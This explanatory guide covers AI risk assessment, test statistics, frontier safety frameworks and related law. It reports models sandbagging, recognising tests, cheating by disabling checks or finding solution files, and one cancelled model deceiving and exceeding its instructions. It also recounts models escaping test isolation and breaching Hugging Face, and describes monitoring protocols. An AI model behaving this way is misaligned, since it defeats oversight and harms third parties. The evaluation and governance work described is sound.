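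Providers may overlook risks more often than they score them badly. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), found that providers generally knew about risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many did not consider the wider implications for rights. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, adds in a summary that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess these risks systematically. Providers could miss fewer risks by going through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights article by article and recording why each right is or is not relevant.

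### When no probability can be defended

Sometimes a company has no basis for estimating a probability. For example, a criminal could use AI voices to flood the ambulance service with thousands of convincing false calls. Nobody has ever done this to the Porto company's customers, but that does not show that the probability is low, because a motivated attacker could appear tomorrow.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor who relies only on observed frequencies could put the probability of such an event at zero. Providers would also benefit from collecting little data, since harms that nobody looks for never appear in the records. The assessor could instead start from an estimate above zero and revise it as evidence arrives, or use the upper end of the plausible range, which deliberately overstates the risk. Both methods work reasonably well for ordinary errors that testing can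 reveal, but less well for attacks, because the initial estimate or the range would be a guess.

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm lists the possible consequences and uses the list to evaluate and control the risk. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor judges severity first and works on estimating probability only where the harm would be serious. They argue that the EU AI Act already works this way, since it bans some uses because of how severe their effects are, whatever the probability. Multiplying probability by severity can make even a catastrophe look minor if its probability is tiny. Developers of frontier models often cannot estimate the probability of harm and use capability thresholds, which a later section describes.

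The Porto company can assume that the attack with false calls happens and consider the consequences. Hundreds of patients might wait behind fake callers, which is clearly unacceptable. The company therefore sets a criterion for the consequences: when calls exceed three times the normal volume, the service must be able to return to manual sorting within two minutes, without losing any call already in the queue. It can test this in a drill while an assessor watches.

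The company should record the probability in the risk file as "unknown", not "low". The entry should also name the person who accepted the remaining risk and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a similar attack on another emergency service. If the consequences would be severe and the company cannot find a control that limits them, it should not release the system for that use.

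## Testing a model and reporting the results

The Porto company based its risk calculation on a test in which the retrained software dangerously underrated 1 in every 4,000 calls. The reliability of that figure depends on how the company chose its test calls, how many it used and how it marked the answers.

The main US guidance on such questions is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and software does the scoring in an automated evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* called the practices preliminary and invited comments until 31 March 2026. There was no sign of a final version by early December. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and adds detail for outside evaluators. The Network's members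 are public bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

Both documents are voluntary guidance, whereas ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, contains requirements. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025), it applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI, and testers choose their techniques according to the system's risks.

### Stating the objective and choosing a test

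Under the NIST draft, evaluators first write down how they will use the result and what ability or behaviour they want to measure (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Suppose the Ohio company has a new version of its customer-service agent. Its objective could be "Decide whether to release version 3.2 by measuring how often it refunds exactly the amount due." This specifies what the engineers should count and which decision depends on the count, whereas "Test the agent's accuracy" is too vague.

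NIST's *Outline* (2025), the plan for a proposed standard on testing, distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The agent could pass verification because it never refunds more than the order's value, but fail validation because the retailer needs partial refunds and the specification omits them.

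The next step is to look for an existing test. The Network recommends recording what each candidate benchmark measures, reading some of its questions and checking its difficulty. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 98 per cent does not help the evaluator choose between them. The evaluator should also record whether the benchmark measures the target directly or only something related to it. One public benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer-service conversations but does not use this retailer's returns policy. The Ohio company could use it to compare suppliers' models but should not base the release decision on it.

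The company needs its own test cases for that decision, and the Network's guidance does not cover how to write them. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives, which could help a company with no testing department.

Some objectives don't suit automated scoring. Smith reports that, according to the NIST draft, benchmarks work best for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers. A program can easily check a refund of $43.20, but people should judge whether the agent handled an angry shopper well.

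### Fixing the protocol and running the test

The protocol is the full test procedure: the cases, the instructions the model receives, its settings and tools, the number of runs and the scoring. The evaluator has to balance comparability between models, resemblance to real use, and cost. Giving every model the same instructions can make a comparison unfair, for instance, because instructions written for one model may suit another badly. The Network recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows the instructions to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

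Engineers usually adjust the instructions several times, and they must not do this on the cases that produce the final score. The Network calls tuning on those cases one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 2 to 5 cases for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the cases for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, with no overlap. With 1,000 cases, that leaves about 250 for the final test. A company looking for rare failures should probably reverse the tuning and test shares, because only the final cases count as evidence.

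If a program cannot check the answers, another language model can grade them. The evaluator then needs people to grade a sample of the same answers to see whether the model's grades match theirs.

The Network recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs before paying for the full test. Evaluators should also read transcripts, especially of failures, because a low score may come from a formatting error or a misunderstood instruction. The company that hosts a model can also affect the result, for instance by running a compressed version that performs worse. Evaluators can detect this with a quick comparison to the developer's published scores.

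### Analysing the results

A score from a limited number of cases has a margin of error, and its size depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of the same kind that the test might have included. The Ohio company needs to know its model's generalized accuracy, because future shoppers will not repeat the test cases.

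Results vary for two reasons: some cases are harder than others, and a model may answer the same case differently each time. Call the first source of variance B and the second W. With n cases and m runs of each, the variance of the average is W/(nm) for benchmark accuracy and B/n + W/(nm) for generalized accuracy. Suppose the agent refunds the right amount in 95 per cent of runs on 400 cases, with B = 0.0275 and W = 0.02. The 95 per cent margins of error are then:

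| Runs per case | Margin for these 400 cases | Margin for similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.4 points | ±2.1 points |
| 5 | ±0.6 points | ±1.7 points |
| 50 | ±0.2 points | ±1.6 points |

Running each case 50 times makes the first margin tiny but hardly shrinks the second. To learn more about future shoppers, the company has to write more cases. A few repeat runs are still worthwhile, because the company cannot separate B from W with a single run of each case.

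Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. They used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The method gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. A small company can use simple averages as long as it reports the right margin of error.

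Averages can also hide how a system fails. Two agents could each succeed in 90 per cent of runs on 100 cases but fail in different ways. If one always fails the same 10 cases, the company can send cases of that type to a person. If the other fails at random, it gets only about 59 of the cases right every time over five runs, and the company can't predict which cases will fail. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the statistical work, describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. The models' answers to any single question were more consistent on the tables.

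Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should treat this kind of reliability as a separate objective. The researchers evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well but could fail when someone reworded a request. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may do better, but running each case several times and in several wordings is an easy precaution.

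They also point out that a harmless formatting error and a deleted database lower accuracy by the same amount. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The Ohio company should therefore report both the number of errors and the amount of money involved.

### Reporting so that others can repeat the test

The retailer can learn little from a percentage without knowing what it covers, so a good summary would be: "Version 3.2 refunded the correct amount in 95 per cent of runs, give or take 1.7 points for similar cases. We ran 400 cases five times each. All were in English and came from May's orders, and none involved deliberate fraud." The NIST draft calls such statements qualified claims.

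To repeat the test, an outsider also needs:

- the exact version of the model, and the company that hosted it
- the instructions, settings and tools, including any safeguards that were switched off
- the cases, the scoring rule and the checks on any automated judge
- the version of the test code, and the full logs of the model and the judge
- the changes made during tuning, with the reasons for them.

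The Princeton University researchers also want evaluators to release transcripts, because a final score does not show whether an agent broke a rule on the way to the right answer.

If all the test questions are published, developers may train later models on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a few sample questions, and to show the complete set to an auditor in confidence.

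### The international standard in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 will cover systems that produce text in response to prompts. Singapore proposed the project, which, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), builds on the country's AI Verify toolkit and its starter kit for testing language model applications. The committee discussed it at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore. By mid-year the project was still at an early stage, with a working draft.

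The proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* treats benchmarking and red-teaming as complementary. Benchmarking compares a system's answers with preset criteria, which red-teaming does not need. For the Ohio company, 400 refund cases are a benchmark, while a tester who spends a day trying to persuade the agent to refund a kettle that does not exist is red-teaming. The proposal covers only attacks made through prompts, not others such as tampering with training data.

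NIST's planned standard on testing would be more general. The outline describes a framework of terms and processes and puts specific methods in an appendix, because the field is changing too quickly to standardise them. NIST intends to submit the text to INCITS, which could then propose it to SC 42. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by large AI developers, welcomed the plan but asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. It contrasted them with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, where the inputs, outputs and risks are well understood. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, so deciding what to test is much harder.

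The Forum also wanted the standard to distinguish models from systems, a distinction that matters to small companies too. The Ohio company's supplier tests the model, but only the Ohio company can test it together with the refund cap, the order records and the retailer's policy.

The ISO/IEC proposal expressly leaves out figures such as a minimum number of prompts. A developer therefore has to work out that number from the failure rate it is willing to accept.

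### How many trials show that a failure is rare

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. When a test has no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent.

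A test can also allow for a failure or two, but it then needs more trials:

| Rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

The company has to choose the number of trials before it starts. If it keeps adding trials after a failure until the result looks good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds. If it repairs the fault instead, it has to test the repaired model on new cases.

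To show that its software dangerously underrates no more than 1 call in 4,000, the Porto company must test it on 12,000 calls without a failure. Software that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail this test, because it would make about three errors in 12,000 calls. Software with half that error rate would have a 22 per cent chance of passing, and software with a tenth of it would have a 74 per cent chance. A system must therefore be much better than its limit to be likely to pass a test of this size.

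Suppose the company's estimate of 1 in 4,000 came from 3 errors in 12,000 calls. The upper bound would then be about 1 in 1,550, or 2.6 times the estimate. So even after a large test, it is quite possible that the estimate is off by a factor of three, which could reverse the company's decision.

The company can get the same evidence from fewer calls by testing the software only on urgent ones, since those are the only calls it can dangerously underrate. If one call in ten is urgent, a limit of one such error in 4,000 calls is the same as one in 400 urgent calls, and 1,200 urgent calls without an error are enough. The company can find these calls in the ambulance service's records, which also show how each patient fared.

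### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the company notices every failure.

Repeating cases breaks the first assumption. If the Porto company runs 1,200 ordinary calls ten times each, it gets 12,000 results. But if the software always gives the same answer to the same call, those results amount to only 1,200 trials, and the bound is 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 4,000. Making test cases by changing the names and addresses in a few hundred basic stories causes much the same problem.

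The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose all 12,000 test calls are in Portuguese and the software passes every one. After release, 5 per cent of calls are in other languages, and the software dangerously underrates 1 in 100 of those. These errors alone amount to 1 in 2,000 calls, twice the limit. A larger Portuguese test would not have helped, because the bound applies only to the kind of calls in the test. If 600 of the 12,000 calls had been in other languages, the test would have produced about six errors on average, and the company would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

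The company should therefore list the groups and conditions that matter and calculate a bound for each. This requires a lot of testing, since 600 clean calls in one group rule out only a rate above 1 in 200. Real use also changes over time, and NIST notes that evaluation results are generally time-bound for this reason.

The bound does not cover deliberate attacks. A fraudster searches for a request that works and then reuses it, rather than picking requests at random, and thirty thousand honest conversations do not show how long that search would take. Red-teaming is better suited to this question, although a red team that finds nothing has not shown that successful attacks are rare.

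Finally, poor marking makes a system look safer than it is. If an automated judge catches only half of the dangerous errors, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Checking a random sample of its verdicts is unlikely to reveal this, because a few hundred answers may contain no dangerous errors. The company can instead plant answers it knows are dangerous and count how many the judge catches.

Mistakes in the answer key also distort results. The Princeton University researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench made agents look overconfident when they were right. After the researchers removed the known errors, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

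### Leaked questions and cheating

A model whose training data included the test questions may have memorised the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve 70 per cent of the others, it will score 79 per cent, although it would score 70 per cent on new questions. An evaluator can check for this gap by testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

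The surest protection is to keep the questions private. To reduce this risk, NIST (2026) launched a programme in July that tests volunteers' models on data the developers never see. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes like those in τ-bench.

A model can also find the answers during the test. The Network lists several ways, including searching the web, disabling checks that the model's work would fail, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. The Ohio company could make this last mistake by storing the correct refund in the same database as the test orders. The Network recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it, and scanning transcripts for signs of cheating. The NIST draft also treats internet access as an important decision, according to Smith.

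### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means adjusting a model's instructions, tools and settings so that it shows the abilities it has. If an evaluator does this badly, the score reflects the evaluator's effort as much as the model's ability. The Network cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute on cyberattack tasks, in which models succeeded more often when each evaluation had a larger budget. A low score on a test with a small budget may therefore show only that the model had too little time.

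Refusals can lower a model's score on a knowledge test. If a model declines 30 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, it cannot score above 70, however much it knows. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge has to reduce the refusals, while one who wants to measure the safety of the finished product should leave the safeguards on. Evaluators should state in the report which of the two they measured.

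The NIST draft covers elicitation under the name "performance optimization". In tests for dangerous capabilities (see the next section), too little elicitation is a more serious error than too much. A company that tests an ordinary product should mostly use the settings its customers will get, since extra tuning could overstate how well the product will work for them.

### Models that recognise a test

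Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that this increasingly affects evaluations for deception and similar behaviour. It argues that evaluators need access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers. Apollo specialises in such tests and has a commercial interest in deeper testing, but the problem is real. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even 30,000 clean trials may reveal little about its behaviour after release.

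A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, much of the evidence on sandbagging comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. Evaluators should therefore keep this text. The Network recommends reporting any passage in which a model writes that it is being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Measuring this unwritten awareness is still an open research problem.

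Developers can at least remove obvious clues. A shopper named "Test User" with order number 12345 is easy to recognise as a test, while a case based on a real conversation, with the personal details changed, is much harder to recognise. The Ohio company could also run the same cases with and without such clues and compare the results. A difference would show that the clues affect the model's behaviour, but finding none would not prove that the model mistook the test for real use. The weekly checks of live conversations provide direct evidence of how the model behaves in real use, which tests before release cannot provide.

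The Network's guidance addresses leaked questions, elicitation and evaluation awareness. The published proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 mentions none of them, though its drafters still have time to add them.

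## Assessing catastrophic risks from frontier models

The Porto company could base its limit on the record of human dispatchers, but a laboratory that trains a frontier model has no such record for the worst things its model might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's control system. The largest developers have therefore written their own procedures, known as frontier safety frameworks, for these risks.

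### Why general standards fit badly

General risk standards start from a system's purpose and setting. A frontier model has no single purpose, since the same model can write refund emails for a shop and search an operating system for security flaws. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), an Oxford-led comparison, found it unclear how the developer of such a model should define scope and context. The developer does know its own internal uses and can learn about customers' uses through contracts and monitoring.

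Developers also have few past harms from which to estimate risk. Aviation standards allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and engineers can test a design against that limit because they have decades of data on how parts fail. Nobody has such data on biological attacks carried out with AI, and collecting it would mean waiting for attacks to happen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that developers have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged.

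The third difficulty is that product safety law mostly applies once a product goes on sale, but a frontier model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run and argues that this also makes the work less burdensome.

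Companies' frontier safety frameworks do not replace ordinary risk assessment, because most of them cover only catastrophic risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists biased outputs among the risks of frontier AI, along with cyberattacks and deceptive content. A laboratory whose frontier model is also used to rank job applicants therefore needs both kinds of assessment.

### The procedure that company frameworks share

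The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the model evaluation organisation METR, shows that companies' policies still differ. For instance, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while NVIDIA and Cohere give more weight to risks in particular fields. But the basic procedure is much the same: companies name a risk, set a capability threshold, test for it, apply safeguards and decide on release.

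A developer needs a rule for deciding which risks to include. According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is "net new" if the model adds to what people could already do without it. The measurability condition is questionable, since a developer could leave out a serious danger because nobody has devised a test for it.

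OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework arranges its thresholds in three tiers. Models in the lowest tier add little to what is already available, and the other two look like this:

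| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
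| Loss of control | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, while monitoring cannot rule out that it evades control |

OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Its tiers for loss of control are also provisional, except those for AI that improves itself.

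The tests measure something close to the threshold, because nobody can safely let a model attack a real power grid. Suppose the laboratory builds 50 practice networks and decides in advance that breaking into fewer than 5 would rule out tier 3. The model breaks into 9. This does not prove that it has reached tier 3, since practice networks may be easier than real ones. The laboratory can pay for a deeper test with outside experts, or it can treat the threshold as reached. OpenAI reports having taken the cautious course with some models when it could not rule a threshold out. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. (The previous section covers weak elicitation and other ways in which a test can mislead.)

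The safeguards a model needs depend on which risk threshold it reaches. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Typical safeguards include filtering out dangerous requests, releasing the model in stages so that outsiders have time to prepare, and protecting its weights from theft. In 2025, Anthropic tied each of its thresholds to a fixed set of such measures, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

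The final step is deciding how to act on the assessment. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Meta's 2025 framework links its risk levels to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Setting out the options beforehand makes it harder for managers to invent a softer one when a launch date is near.

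### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

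The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not conclusively prove compliance. But the duties behind it are binding, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter's ten commitments are divided into measures and are summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The last column of the table draws mainly on Ziosi and colleagues' reading of five companies' frameworks from 2025.

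| Commitment and measures | What the provider does | How company frameworks compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework (1.1–1.4) | Creates, implements and updates a framework, and notifies the EU's AI Office | Similar document, with no duty to send it to a regulator |
| 2. Identification (2.1–2.2) | Follows a structured process to find risks and writes scenarios for each | Most start from a fixed list of risks |
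| 3. Analysis (3.1–3.5) | Gathers outside information, tests the model, models and estimates each risk, and monitors after release | Mostly model tests, often with no clear estimate of risk |
| 4. Acceptance (4.1–4.2) | Sets acceptance criteria and decides whether to continue with development, marketing or use | Capability thresholds serve as the criteria, often with little justification |
| 5. Safety (5.1) | Applies safeguards throughout the model's life | Similar, though companies seldom explain how they will carry them out |
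| 6. Security (6.1–6.2) | Protects the model from theft and unauthorised release | Similar |
| 7. Model Report (7.1–7.7) | Reports to the AI Office before marketing the model and keeps the report current | Companies publish reports and choose the level of detail |
| 8. Responsibility (8.1–8.3) | Assigns responsibilities, provides resources and promotes a healthy risk culture | Responsible people or groups named, resources mostly left vague |
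| 9. Incidents (9.1–9.4) | Tracks serious incidents and reports them to authorities | Some have incident procedures |
| 10. Records (10.1–10.2) | Documents its work and publishes summaries where necessary | Publication at the company's discretion |

*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that providers will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art. A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This keeps the Code from going out of date as quickly as a fixed list of tests would, but providers have to follow the research and cannot simply repeat last year's assessment.

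Under Measure 4.1, the provider defines risk tiers much like OpenAI's, based on the model's capabilities. It may also use other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave in a certain way. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The provider also builds in a safety margin. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 10 on the practice networks and the laboratory expects better tools to double its model's score within a year, it should act when the model scores 5.

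Under Measure 1.1, the provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The Code already contains this requirement, although Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes it as a proposal. The Commission has been discussing with signatories how to make these estimates well. One idea is to combine forecasts from the whole industry, drawing on trends in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency.

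Forecasts are useful because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a laboratory needs nine months to install stronger protection for its weights, and estimates a 30 per cent chance that a model will pass the next tier within that time. It has to start now or accept that it may need to hold back a finished model. A single forecast date, such as "mid-2028", would not show this risk. A provider should therefore state a range with probabilities and, when it updates the framework, compare its earlier forecasts with what happened.

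Developers writing their first safety framework can start from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template based mainly on the Code. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the rules and does not believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### What frameworks and ISO standards each lack

Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and product safety documents such as ISO 14971. The companies have since revised some of their frameworks, but the main criticism still applies to thresholds like those in the table of tiers.

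One criticism of capability thresholds is that they don't measure risk. In ISO's terms, a risk criterion refers to the likelihood and severity of consequences, but a threshold such as "gives a novice meaningful help" refers to neither. It doesn't specify how many novices would try, how many would succeed, or how many people would die. As a result, nobody can say whether a company's tier 3 for cyberattacks represents the same level of risk as its tier 3 for biological weapons, or whether "High" at one company matches "High" at another.

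The frameworks also tend to leave out steps that standards treat as routine. Most cover a set list of risks and don't describe how the company would identify new ones. Many cite red-teaming without making clear whether it is meant to find risks or test safeguards. Companies that use several methods seldom explain how they combine the results. They may do some of this work internally, but outsiders can't assess it.

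The risk management standards ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, and such standards rarely include outside testing. They also lack a useful feature of Anthropic's and Microsoft's frameworks, a quick first check that triggers a full assessment if it finds warning signs. ISO reviews its standards every five years, but frontier models become outdated much sooner.

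Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two, with explicit links between thresholds and risk. This is right in principle, but the links are hard to establish. To convert "gives a novice meaningful help" into expected deaths, a developer would have to estimate the number of would-be attackers, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A sensible compromise is to write down each step from capability to harm, give ranges where there is evidence, and mark the steps that are guesses.

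### The consensus standard that began in 2026

On 16 June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced a US project to write a standard, INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The standard will cover the whole process of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, including the risk that they assist with cyberattacks and biological threats.

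INCITS, the accredited body that also prepares American positions on ISO's AI drafts, runs the project. Rohit Israni, who chairs its AI committee, heads the company CertientAI. The Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers support, is closely involved, and its director, Chris Meserole, chaired a session about the work at ANSI's summit in July. ANSI listed speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley for the session. The June announcement invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join the project.

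In June the project was still recruiting, and no draft had become public by early December, so developers can't yet claim to follow the standard. Those who want to influence the text should join early, because the basic choices will be hard to reverse later. The most important choice is whether the standard will contain thresholds or only require developers to set their own. If it only requires developers to set their own, it will make frameworks easier to compare but no stricter.

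### What state laws make developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, turned the voluntary frameworks into a legal duty. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish:

- a framework that explains its capability thresholds, safeguards, security, internal governance and use of outside assessors, and follow it
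- any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days
- a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.

The developer must also notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general model, though New York allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. (A later section covers the states' audit duties.)

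SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but it names none of them and does not require conformity with any. OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its Californian framework, states that its approach is "informed by" sources including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This reveals little about which clauses OpenAI follows. Developers will find it harder to be so brief once INCITS publishes its standard, because there will then be a national standard on exactly this subject.

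*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check it. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen these checks. Until it does, a developer's main legal risk is breaking the commitments in its own framework, which gives it a reason to commit to less.

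### A company's own standard stops a release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, pointed to high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

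By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A model that oversteps its instructions is most dangerous in this kind of work, because nobody is watching each step.

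On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that month, with stronger safeguards, but the model's successor failed because of how it behaved. A framework based only on capability thresholds would miss this kind of problem. Developers should also set limits on behaviour, such as the share of test tasks in which a model may exceed its permissions or misreport what it did.

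The case is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a product shortly before launch. It is weaker evidence about the standard itself, because an outsider who hears only that a model "didn't quite meet the bar" can't tell how far it fell short or whether the next model will face the same bar.

### Escapes from test environments

The worst known failures of 2026 happened before the models were released. In one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

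OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, he also saw an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI.

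OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's response. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It also cut more of its test environments off from the internet and extended its monitoring:

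1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step.
2. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, including the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
3. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary appears, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

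Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to monitor only the models it already considers dangerous. The Hugging Face incident shows the flaw in this approach, because OpenAI misjudged which models were dangerous.

Models can also fail during ordinary internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long tasks failed in new ways when staff used it, which the release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* held that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those in aviation, but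 OpenAI treats that as a future goal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

### Do rules tied to marketing reach internal development?

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies when a model escapes during a test and reaches another company's live servers. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers the escape. A regulator could reply that the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that another company's live servers count as such conditions.

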